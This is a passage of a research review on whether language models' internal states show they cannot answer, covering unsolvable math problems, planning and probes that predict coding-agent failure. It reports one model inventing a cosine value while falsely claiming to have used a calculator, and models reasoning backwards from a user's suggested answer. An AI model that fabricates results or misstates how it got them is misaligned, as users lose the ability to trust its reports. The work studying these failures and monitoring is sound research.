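The unknown-entity feature and the single-fault direction may still work in a similar way. The feature is active on "Michael Joordan", a slight distortion of a familiar name, and the direction may be detecting slight distortions of familiar code. If so, both could miss errors in material that looks familiar. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy because his name was familiar, and a fluent program that solves the wrong problem could likewise look familiar throughout.

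## Whether models decline unsolvable problems as they decline unknown names

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline questions about unfamiliar people by default, because "can't answer" features stay active unless something suppresses them. If the same default applied to everything the model can't do, it would also decline calculations it can't perform. The Anthropic researchers who traced that circuit studied one such calculation, the cosine of 23,423.

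The value exists, but finding it takes several steps. Subtracting 3,727 full turns of 2π from the angle in radians leaves about 5.57, and the cosine of that is about 0.755. The model can't do this directly, but it gave a value anyway and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The attribution graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the researchers think the model was guessing. Their method finds only part of what a model computes, so they could not rule out steps the method missed.

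In a second prompt, the user gave a hint by claiming to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards from the hint, divided 4 by 5, and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for this division, 0.8 became less likely. When they changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning led to the new answer. But on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and the model got the root right whatever answer the user suggested.

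The refusal default did not stop the model from inventing a value for the cosine. Attribution graphs can't explain this, because they trace the effects of active features, not why other features stayed inactive. Recognising an ordinary type of mathematics question may suppress the default, as recognising Andrej Karpathy's name did. Alternatively, the default may respond mainly to names and facts.

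More generally, a model might fail to decline because it has no internal signal that it can't answer, or because it has a signal that doesn't affect its reply. Its training might also have rewarded attempts over refusals, which could weaken either the signal or its effect on the reply. This third explanation is compatible with either of the first two.

### Problems with a missing premise

Researchers mostly study unanswerable problems, because the right response is then clear. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a question as answerable if its context supports exactly one answer. Removing a premise usually leaves many possible answers, while adding a contradiction leaves none.

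*Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024) introduced an early test set, UMWP, with 2,600 unanswerable problems and as many answerable ones. Two annotators made the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary word problems, and three volunteers checked the results. Some of the altered problems lack a key number, and others ask about an object they never mention.

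*When Not to Answer* (2024) gives an example of GPT-4 answering an unanswerable problem. Paige has 43 mathematics problems and 12 science problems for homework and finishes 44 of them at school. How many mathematics problems are left? The answer depends on how many of the 44 were mathematics, but GPT-4 subtracted 44 from the total of 55 and answered 11. On such problems, it often gave the answer to the original, answerable version. It may have recognised the type of problem and overlooked the change.

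### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that reasoning models are worse at declining unanswerable questions than other models, even though they have time to notice that something is missing. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out necessary details, such as a dog's weight when asking how much of a drug to give it. For three of the mathematics and science datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

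The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A reply counted as an abstention if it avoided a direct answer, for instance by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. A small Llama model judged the replies and matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their base models. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 model was built on Llama 3.3, and s1.1 was built on Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average, including on mathematics and science, the subjects this training targets. For s1.1, abstention fell while accuracy on answerable questions rose.

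A second comparison tested the copies of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1, released for each stage of its training. Training on example answers and on people's preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but training on example answers sharply reduced it when the context lacked necessary details. The last stage, which rewarded answers that software could check, mostly in mathematics and instruction following, lowered abstention again. This is good evidence that training on correctness can make a model less willing to decline, though it doesn't show whether the internal signal changed too.

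Longer reasoning can have a similar effect without further training. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it answered more problems correctly, but its abstention did not improve on altered grade-school problems and fell on UMWP. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A model may commit to what it has already written, as Welch and colleagues found when reasoning raised the probability of wrong answers.

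The chains of thought contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did. But counting these expressions as abstentions also produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself. Doubt in a chain of thought is therefore a poor signal unless it concerns the missing information.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

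*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote long, repetitive chains of thought on problems with a missing premise, without identifying what was missing. Gu and colleagues measured how often models failed to notice such a gap and how often they noticed it but answered anyway, using a language model to judge whether each chain of thought recognised that information was missing. Their test questions covered mathematics, history, science and medical diagnosis.

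The table divides the replies into three groups, whose sizes are calculated from the detection and abstention rates. The calculation assumes that models never abstained without detecting the gap, which was true of all 200 abstentions the researchers checked by hand.

| Model and training | Gap not noticed | Noticed, but answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B, original | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
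| With rewards for abstaining | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| With a required verdict first | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking, original | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| With rewards for abstaining | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
| With a required verdict first | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Both failures were common in the original models. In about a third of DeepSeek's failures and 40% of Qwen's, the model wrote that something was missing but answered anyway. In the rest, its text gave no sign that anything was missing, although its hidden states may have contained one.

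The last method trained the model to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not. The training also rewarded replies that matched this verdict, which largely explains why the middle column is almost empty. The method lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

Simply instructing the models to check the information first, without any training, also raised abstention substantially, to 52.7% for DeepSeek and 65.8% for Qwen. Qwen then noticed the gap in 72.8% of cases, almost exactly as often as after training to give a verdict, so much of its original failure to notice came from not checking.

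But models don't always decline unsolvable problems even when they are allowed to. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, told five open reasoning models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so between 17% and 54% of the time on competition problems altered to be unsolvable, and between 31% and 82% of the time on the easier problems in UMWP. In some failures, the model invented details, such as a handling charge of $9.99. In others, it kept returning to the missing information, such as the definition of an operation ⊗, until it ran out of tokens.

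When Liu and colleagues interrupted these endless chains and asked for an answer, the models said "I don't know" at least once on more than half of the problems. Some of these replies could have been accidental, since each chain offered many chances to give one. The researchers therefore also asked why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often explained it correctly. But that question tells the model that the problem is unanswerable, which makes the flaw much easier to find.

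### Hidden states that mark a problem as unsolvable

Researchers can use probes to look for the signal without giving the model such a hint. Liu and colleagues trained probes on hidden activations from models' reasoning about 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. At each point in the reasoning, they averaged the probe's predictions over all tokens so far. The accuracy of this average rose as the reasoning continued and exceeded 80% by the end for most models.

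This figure includes problems that the models did decline, but it still implies a gap between signal and behaviour. Suppose that half of the test problems are unanswerable and a probe classifies 80% of all problems correctly. The probe then flags at least 60% of the unanswerable problems, even if all its errors fall on them. If the model declines only 17% of the unanswerable problems, there are at least 43% that the probe flags from the model's hidden states but the model does not decline.

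The researchers then used a probe to monitor the model's reasoning and prompt it to abstain when necessary. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. Part of this gain may come simply from interrupting the model. Dynasor-CoT, which stops the reasoning when intermediate answers agree, raised abstention to 35.9% without such a probe.

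Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing information or adding contradictions. For five of the seven models, the table gives the cosine similarity of the two probes' directions, followed by each probe's AUROC.

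| Model | Cosine | Is it solvable? | Will the model treat it as solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.255 | 0.655 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.349 | 0.728 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.473 | 0.790 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.504 | 0.872 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.380 | 0.814 | 0.884 |

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to count license plates with two different letters that "must be the same". The first probe indicated that the problem was unsolvable. The second indicated that the model would try to solve it anyway, and it did, answering 1,170.

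In the reasoning models, the solvability signal was above chance from the start of the chain of thought and changed little afterwards. The signal for the model's eventual verdict began weaker and grew until the final answer. A model may therefore detect a flaw in the problem before its verdict is settled. But the AUROC of 0.655 in Llama 3.1 8B is low, so some of its failures may come from the lack of a clear signal.

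Prompts that warned of unsolvable problems mostly changed the second probe's predictions. When Gemma was told that a problem was probably unsolvable, 55% of these predictions flipped without a flip in the solvability prediction, while only 8% of solvability predictions flipped without a flip in the second probe's. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the warning changes a model's reports more than its knowledge. However, the labels used to train the probes partly explain this result. The second probe was trained to predict the model's reply, so its prediction should change when the reply does, whereas the first was trained to predict whether the problem is solvable, which a warning cannot change.

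It is also unclear whether the first probe detects unsolvability itself. The solvable problems came from well-known datasets, and the unsolvable ones were edited copies of them. The probe could do well by detecting awkward wording or small changes to a familiar text, as the direction for single faults in code may have done. Testing it on edited problems that are still solvable would distinguish these explanations.

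### Steering models to decline

If the solvability signal feeds into the same decision as the signal for unfamiliar names, strengthening it should produce more refusals. Xiros and colleagues tested this by adding their directions to the hidden states while the model wrote. In Qwen3 4B, strong steering increased refusals indiscriminately. For two of the three directions tested, the share of solvable problems the model declined rose from about 1% to between 60% and 80%.

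The researchers then steered only at tokens where the first probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable. This increased refusals on unsolvable problems and left most solvable ones unaffected, and it also worked in Qwen3 30B. The signal in these models contains enough information to improve abstention, but the models do not fully use it.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, the same steering along the direction for unsolvable problems moved the probes' readings but left abstention unchanged at every strength. In Llama, however, Che and Li reproduced 89% of the usual difference in abstention by copying a direction for unknown names. This contrast favours separate signals, although the two experiments changed different tokens and used different methods.

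The failure may also come from how the researchers chose the direction. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) computed many differences between the averages for unanswerable and answerable questions about a passage. According to Xiros and colleagues, it selected directions by their effect on abstention rather than by how well they classified questions, and could then control abstention directly. A similar search on mathematics might find a direction that works in Llama.

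Evidence from probes also suggests that a missing premise and an unfamiliar name produce different signals. The probe that Heindrich and colleagues trained on passages worked well on equations with an undefined variable but poorly on questions about unknown celebrities. The signal may depend on whether information is missing from the prompt or from the model, rather than on whether the question involves mathematics or facts.

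### Guess rates on factual questions

Models still often guess at facts they don't know. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis (2026), measures this with what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

The guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. Correct answers do not count, so a model can give more wrong answers than another and still have a lower guess rate. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its guess rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Another model gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and declines 40. Its guess rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

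In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort still guessed on 51% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm noted that accuracy had not fallen.

A low rate does not by itself show that a model can tell what it knows, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Judging the underlying signal would also require knowing how many questions a model declined but could have answered.

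These differences may reflect training more than knowledge. Brzezinka found that several models never refused questions about invented people and cities, although their hidden states separated invented names from real ones. For facts, an unused signal therefore explains the failure to refuse better than a missing one. For unsolvable mathematics problems, both explanations seem to apply.

### Whether the two kinds of abstention go together

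A model that abstains well on facts may not abstain well on mathematics. In AbstentionBench, models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but did much worse on many questions with missing details. No model was consistently best. More accurate models tended to abstain more on altered grade-school math problems, but less on questions about facts that had changed since their training.

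Some influences on abstention carry across subjects. Reasoning training reduced abstention on average across the benchmark, and a prompt listing situations in which to abstain increased it. Gu and colleagues trained their models mostly on mathematics, yet abstention improved on a test that included history and medicine. A general readiness to answer, like the one Moran and Whiting found in models' statements about their own abilities, could explain these effects without a shared uncertainty signal. All of Gu and colleagues' unanswerable questions were unanswerable because the prompt left out necessary information, so their training would not necessarily make a model better at declining questions about unknown people.

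Treating every reply as either an answer or a refusal can also hide useful differences. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses 274 human-checked mathematics and other reasoning problems with missing premises, and distinguishes five kinds of reply. A model may silently invent the premise, state an assumption, abstain, give an answer in terms of the missing value, or ask for it. For the dog's medicine, a formula for the dose based on the dog's weight would be more helpful than "I don't know".

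### Problems that are merely too hard

Learning to decline flawed problems does not teach a model to decline sound problems that it can't solve, such as finding the cosine of 23,423. The rewards that Gu and colleagues used may even discourage declining sound problems, because doing so earned −1 point, while a wrong answer earned 0 and a correct answer earned 1. On a flawed problem, declining earned 1 point and answering earned 0.

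Suppose a model believes that a problem is flawed with probability q, and that it would solve a sound version with probability s. Its expected rewards are

declining: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

answering: (1 − q)s

Declining is better when q is greater than (1 + s)/(2 + s). But if the model is sure that the problem is sound, q is 0, and declining earns −1 while even a wrong answer earns 0. A model would learn to admit that it can't solve a sound problem only if a wrong answer scored lower than declining.

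It is harder to define the right response when nobody knows how hard a problem is. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Astra's other 66 attempts reached the spending limit without a verified solution. The model kept trying, but the results don't show whether it expected to fail. Giving up would not always have been wise, since Astra disproved one more conjecture after exceeding the spending limit, at a cost of $405.

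## Whether hidden states show that a plan or an agent's run will fail

A plan can fail even when the planner knows every rule. In Blocksworld, a standard planning test, an arm rearranges stacks of blocks and can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and no other block is on top. A signal for unfamiliar names would have nothing to detect in such a failure, as in arithmetic.

### Two planning abilities

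In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on ACPBench-Hard, which has 130 problems for each of eight planning tasks. The models answered directly, after a chain of thought, or as agents that kept notes in files. The researchers then asked whether a single planning ability could explain which problems each model solved.

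Two abilities explained the results better. In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of solving a problem is

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the problem's difficulty on each, and σ, the function used in logistic regression, turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two numbers are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of success is 0.18, and raising the first to 1 would increase it only to 0.2. A version in which the abilities could compensate for each other predicted new answers little better than a version with a single ability.

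Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. For example, if block C sits on block B, the arm can't pick up B, but picking up C would leave B clear.

The second ability, structural enumeration, requires considering many possible sequences of actions. It is needed to determine whether a situation can ever be reached, such as the arm holding two blocks at once. It is also needed to identify landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan. For instance, if block B has to move to another stack, it must at some point be clear, with nothing on top of it.

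Operational reasoning improved with larger models and longer reasoning, while structural enumeration stayed almost flat.

### What hidden states reveal about a planning answer

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models had information they failed to use. They gave the models candidate answers and asked whether each was valid, then trained a linear probe to judge the same candidates from the hidden states. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models.

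| Task | Probe accuracy | Probe right but model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All eight tasks | 0.66 | 32.0% |
| Predicting the next state | 0.88 | 45.0% |
| Reachable states | 0.71 | 25.2% |
| Landmarks | about 0.58 | 30.2% |
| Reachable actions | about 0.58 | 29.7% |

When the task was to predict the next state, the hidden states usually distinguished valid from invalid answers, but the models often misjudged which were valid. For landmarks and reachable actions, the hidden states contained much less accessible information. As with unsolvable mathematics problems, some failures occur because the model doesn't use a signal it has, while others seem to occur because the signal is weak or missing.

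The 50% figure may understate how well the models can judge. When the researchers posed the benchmark's tasks as yes-or-no questions, models averaged about 85% accuracy at predicting the next state. That average may cover different models, but part of the gap between probe and model could come from how the question was asked.

Another experiment suggests why the signal is weak for structural enumeration. On reachable states, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of problems correctly with a chain of thought and 70.0% when the researchers gave it a complete, verified list of what could be reached. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because of errors in its programs. On reachable actions, the complete list raised accuracy only from 6.9% to 10.0%, so the model had other difficulties too. Still, a hidden state can't show that an answer conflicts with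 a list the model never worked out. The same limit may have affected Poulis and colleagues' probes on long counting problems.

Fine-tuning a model on plans can make its hidden states distinguish valid actions from invalid ones. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained versions of Gemma 2 9B on sequences of valid actions. They then stopped each plan at a random step, listed the possible valid and invalid next actions, and trained probes to tell the two apart. The probes could do so even in some models whose output probabilities separated valid from invalid actions poorly. Training on varied random sequences generally produced better representations than training on the shortest plans.

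Both studies tested the probes on answers or actions that the researchers supplied. Emami and colleagues also discarded every plan in which the model had chosen an invalid action. The results show that hidden states can contain information about whether a step is allowed, but they don't show whether hidden states can be used to detect that the model's own plan is going wrong.

### Predicting failure in the first rounds

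Studies of agents test this more directly, because they record whether the agent eventually succeeds. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The models followed crafting recipes in a text game called TextCraft and bought products matching a description in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each model made 800 runs in each environment. After each round, a logistic probe used the hidden state at the last token of the model's action to predict whether the run would fail. The researchers tested each probe only on tasks it had not been trained on.

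In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third, and later exceeded 0.92. For Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, the probe became informative only after the second round.

The researchers then used the probes and a few features of the agent's behaviour to predict which runs would fail. They checked each run after each of the first six rounds and stopped it if its predicted risk of failure exceeded a threshold. They set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded passed all six checks. This reduced the number of generated tokens by between 24.7% and 60.2%, depending on the model and environment.

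These AUROCs compare runs of different tasks, so both they and the savings may partly reflect task difficulty. Suppose an agent always fails half of its tasks and always solves the other half, and all runs are equally long. A monitor that detected only which tasks were hard, and nothing about how a particular run was going, could stop the runs on hard tasks after one round and save almost half of the tokens without losing a success.

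Ruan and colleagues found that monitors using only behaviour did worse than hidden-state probes. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, with a target of keeping 95% of successes, the behavioural monitor saved 9.9% of tokens and the probe saved 41.6%. But the behavioural features were token probabilities, lengths and counts of error messages, none of which described the task itself, so the probe's advantage could come from information about how hard each task is.

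The sharp rise in WebShop is better evidence of a signal that develops during the run, because a task's difficulty doesn't change between the first round and the third. However, the first rounds may reveal that difficulty, for instance if the search results show that few products match the request. The signal would then be similar in every attempt at that task. The agents attempted each TextCraft task eight times and each WebShop task four times, so the same data would allow a comparison between attempts at the same task.

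### Looking ahead to later edits

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by coding agents using two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The agents tried to fix real software problems from two benchmarks, SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. The researchers tested the program after every edit and trained probes to predict the test results from the models' hidden states throughout the run.

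The best probes predicted whether the current program passed all its tests with AUROCs of up to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. Probes also transferred between the two benchmarks without retraining. Their AUROCs for predicting full correctness and a reduction in failing tests were 0.63 to 0.78 after transfer, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on the original benchmark.

The researchers then trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests several steps later. The table gives approximate results for Laguna.

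| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent programs up to about 25 steps before writing them. Task difficulty alone can't easily explain the figures. A hard task is still hard 25 steps later, so a signal that reflected only difficulty should not fade so quickly.

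But these predictions may have a simpler explanation than foresight, because the agents rarely edited their programs. Laguna's runs on SWE-Bench-Verified had a median of 55 steps and a median of two edits. The program is therefore often unchanged ten steps later, so a probe can predict its test result by judging the current program.

The probes may also detect how far the run has progressed. The researchers labelled every step before the first edit with the test result of the original program. That program contains the problem the agent has to fix, so it normally fails, and it can't have fewer failing tests than at the start because nothing has changed yet. A probe could therefore do better than chance by detecting whether the agent had edited anything yet or was about to. Retraining the probes on shuffled labels lowered AUROC to 0.5, which shows that the hidden states contain information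 about the labels but not what that information is.

A stricter test would use only the steps after the first edit and before the test result changes. The evidence for foresight would be much stronger if a probe could predict that change better than a probe that reads only the current program's quality. Silva and colleagues also caution that their results do not show that the agents use this information when choosing actions.

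### Comparing attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reused the SWE-Bench-Verified runs, which include ten attempts by each model at each of 500 tasks. They read hidden states at four layers after one, three, five and ten turns, and trained linear probes to predict whether the run would succeed. They separated comparisons within a task from comparisons between tasks, as in Bulut's work on mathematics.

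The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. After correction for the number of tests, only one combination of turn and layer differed significantly from chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen. The method could detect a strong signal, since a feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.0. The Laguna data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not one of 0.53.

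The hidden states did contain other information. Probes could identify which software project the agent was working on almost perfectly, and estimate the length of the run so far with an R² of up to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Length alone predicted success across tasks better than the hidden states did. For Laguna, a baseline that used only the position in the text, its logarithm and the number of turns had a pooled AUROC 0.029 to 0.093 higher than the best probe at every point tested. Within tasks, the baseline's AUROC was barely above chance, at 0.502 to 0.503.

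These results are compatible with those of Silva and colleagues, who asked whether the program at a given step passes its tests and read hidden states throughout the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues asked whether the whole run would succeed and stopped at the tenth turn, about a fifth or a quarter of the way through a typical run, when there may be no new code to judge.

Larger collections of runs give the same result for monitors that read only the text. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and agent software. In the largest set, 87.5% of the agents had run tests by 20,000 tokens, but only 32.8% had edited any code. A small language model fine-tuned to predict failure from those first 20,000 tokens had a within-task AUROC of 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). Training a simpler predictor only on differences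 between attempts at the same task did not help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also used nearly half of these runs, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### Later readings and weaker models

The signal becomes stronger as a run continues, at least for some agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the text and behaviour of coding agents built on three Llama 3 models, with these results:

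| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. This comparison avoids changes caused by short runs dropping out of the later rows. For the Qwen and Laguna runs, predictors based on behaviour stayed near chance in the early turns and reached 0.656 only with the complete run.

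Some studies measure progress as a percentage of a run's final length, which can make early prediction look better than it is because nobody knows the final length during the run. In a reconstruction of an earlier monitor, AUROC was 0.630 a quarter of the way through the run, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that gave the monitor a similar amount of text. Final length alone reached an AUROC of 0.614, so the percentage had probably leaked information about how long the run would last.

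Agents can also change their approach after a signal is measured. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. On one benchmark, 86.8% of runs contained an explicit change of approach, and runs averaged 8.5 changes each. Halfway through a run, none of the signals tested, including token probabilities and stated confidence, had an average AUROC above 0.60. A signal may correctly indicate that the current search is unlikely to work, and the agent may then succeed with a different one.

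Stronger models tend to fail less predictably. Across the 17 models that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared, within-task AUROC correlated at −0.66 with capability. It was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The figures for individual models are rough because the comparison contained only 1,000 pairs of successful and failed attempts in total. AUROC after ten turns was also lower for the larger model within the Llama family, at 0.569 with 405 billion parameters and 0.636 with 8 billion.

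The predictors did no better than chance on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger coding model than Qwen3.6-35B, even after twenty turns. Perhaps weak agents fail visibly, by repeating commands or producing error messages, while strong agents more often fail by writing a plausible but wrong fix. If so, a monitor that works on a small model could become less useful as models improve.

This may explain part of the difference between Ruan and colleagues' results and those for coding agents. Ruan and colleagues used small models, and their runs lasted at most ten or twenty rounds, so the third round came relatively late in a run. But the most important difference is probably that they compared runs of different tasks.

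### Whether there is a bad run to detect

Monitoring a run can improve predictions of its success only if the task and model don't fully determine the outcome. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, estimated how much outcomes vary between attempts, using two Llama models that tried each of 522 software problems at least four times. Problem difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between attempts by the same model accounted for 42%. So a model often fails a problem that it solves in other attempts.

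However, predictors that read the text of a run could not identify them. On a separate set of runs by seven recent models, the predictors had a pooled AUROC of about 0.62. Predicting failure from the share of other models that failed the same problem, without using the run, reached an AUROC of 0.92. Adding the predictors' scores to this measure of difficulty and the model's identity barely changed the AUROC.

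Each of the seven models tried each problem only once, so comparisons within a problem were between different models. The predictors ranked these pairs correctly about 60% of the time, but only 42% of the time when the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed. They had apparently learned to recognise the stronger models' style.

Shi and Assunção did not test hidden states, which might contain information that the text lacks. But some differences between attempts may not exist yet when a monitor checks them early. If two runs differ only because one agent chooses a wrong fix at step 40, no signal at step 10 could fully distinguish them.

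### When stopping a run pays

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also calculated how good a monitor would have to be to make stopping runs early worthwhile. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks the agent solved. They then added simulated monitors, each with a chosen within-task AUROC, that could stop a run after five turns.

In the Laguna runs, a monitor increased the number of tasks solved only when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors reach 0.50 to 0.55 that early in a run. In the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens.

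One reason may be that a sensible policy already gives easy tasks a small budget, and most runs on those tasks succeed, so most alarms are false. For example, if an agent solves a task in 90 of 100 runs, a monitor that flags 70% of failures and 20% of successes would stop 7 runs that would have failed and 18 that would have succeeded.

Knowing which tasks are easy helped much more. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 53 tasks when it tried them in turn. It solved 162 when a policy chose tasks using the other model's results, close to the 173 it solved when a policy used Qwen's true success rates. Both policies also used the average number of tokens each task took in the recorded runs, so the gains would be smaller for new tasks.

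Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarting a run instead of abandoning the task. With a limit of 75,000 tokens per task, restarting the runs that a predictor flagged solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same number at random. Almost all of this gain came from not restarting runs of easy tasks. Choosing which runs to restart within a task contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points. In 216 of 224 settings, letting every run continue did better than either kind of restart and used fewer tokens on average.

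An agent that restarts loses what it has learned about the code. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which keeps the edits from the abandoned run. In one setting, keeping the edits raised the share of problems solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it to 66.8%. A weak failure signal may therefore be more useful for prompting an agent to reconsider its work than for discarding that work.

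### Finding the faulty step

A signal may be easier to find once the error has happened. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used hidden states to detect when a model chose the wrong tool or gave it faulty inputs, with up to 86.4% accuracy. This task requires judging a single action rather than predicting the result of a long run.

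In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave small open models transcripts of completed runs in which other systems had failed, and asked which step had caused the failure. They also trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each step and picked the step with the highest score.

On transcripts averaging nine steps, Qwen 2.5 7B named the step with the error at most 14.3% of the time, while the probe found it 47.6% of the time. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Much stronger models did better when asked directly. Anthropic's Opus 5, for example, found 50.8% of the errors in the shorter transcripts and 35.7% in the longer ones.

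Task difficulty can't explain the probe's success, because the probe compares steps within the same run. But it was trained on labelled examples, so it could have learned that errors tend to occur at certain positions or in the work of certain agents. Zheng and colleagues compared it with prompts but not with a rule based only on position. The percentages also suggest that the test sets contained only 63 and 28 transcripts.

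The researchers then tried to make the models use the information. They identified attention heads that focused on the faulty step and others that strongly influenced the answer, then used the step that the first group focused on to change the output of the second. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on the shorter transcripts to 30.2%. The model's attention therefore contained the information, although it had rarely affected the answer.

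The models read other systems' transcripts and were told that each had ended in failure, so this result doesn't show that an agent can detect its own error during a run. The result does fit the pattern in written code, where within-problem signals appeared once there was a finished program to read.

### Testing a factual signal on an agent

No published experiment appears to have applied a probe trained on factual questions, or a known-entity feature, to a plan or an agent's run. The successful probes for these tasks were all trained on planning problems or agents' transcripts. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) comes close. It trained probes to separate successful from failed runs in two simulated environments, and noted that accuracy in one was similar to that of earlier probes for true and false statements. But probes that use different directions could still have similar accuracy.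 *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looked inside a robot-control model for interpretable features related to failure, but it trained its sparse autoencoder on the robot's runs.

Researchers could use the runs that Silva and colleagues recorded to test whether a probe trained on trivia also predicts failure in agent runs. They could train the probe on one of the two models, freeze it, and compare its scores for successful and failed attempts at the same task, both early and late in the run. If the scores separated success from failure only across different tasks, the probe might be detecting task difficulty, and if they did so only near the end of a run, it might be responding to finished answers.

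The known-entity features would be most likely to help when a run depends on recalling a name. A coding agent that calls a nonexistent library function makes much the same mistake as a model that invents a biography, and an unfamiliar-name signal might catch it. A warning seems less likely when every function name is real but the agent calls the functions in the wrong order.

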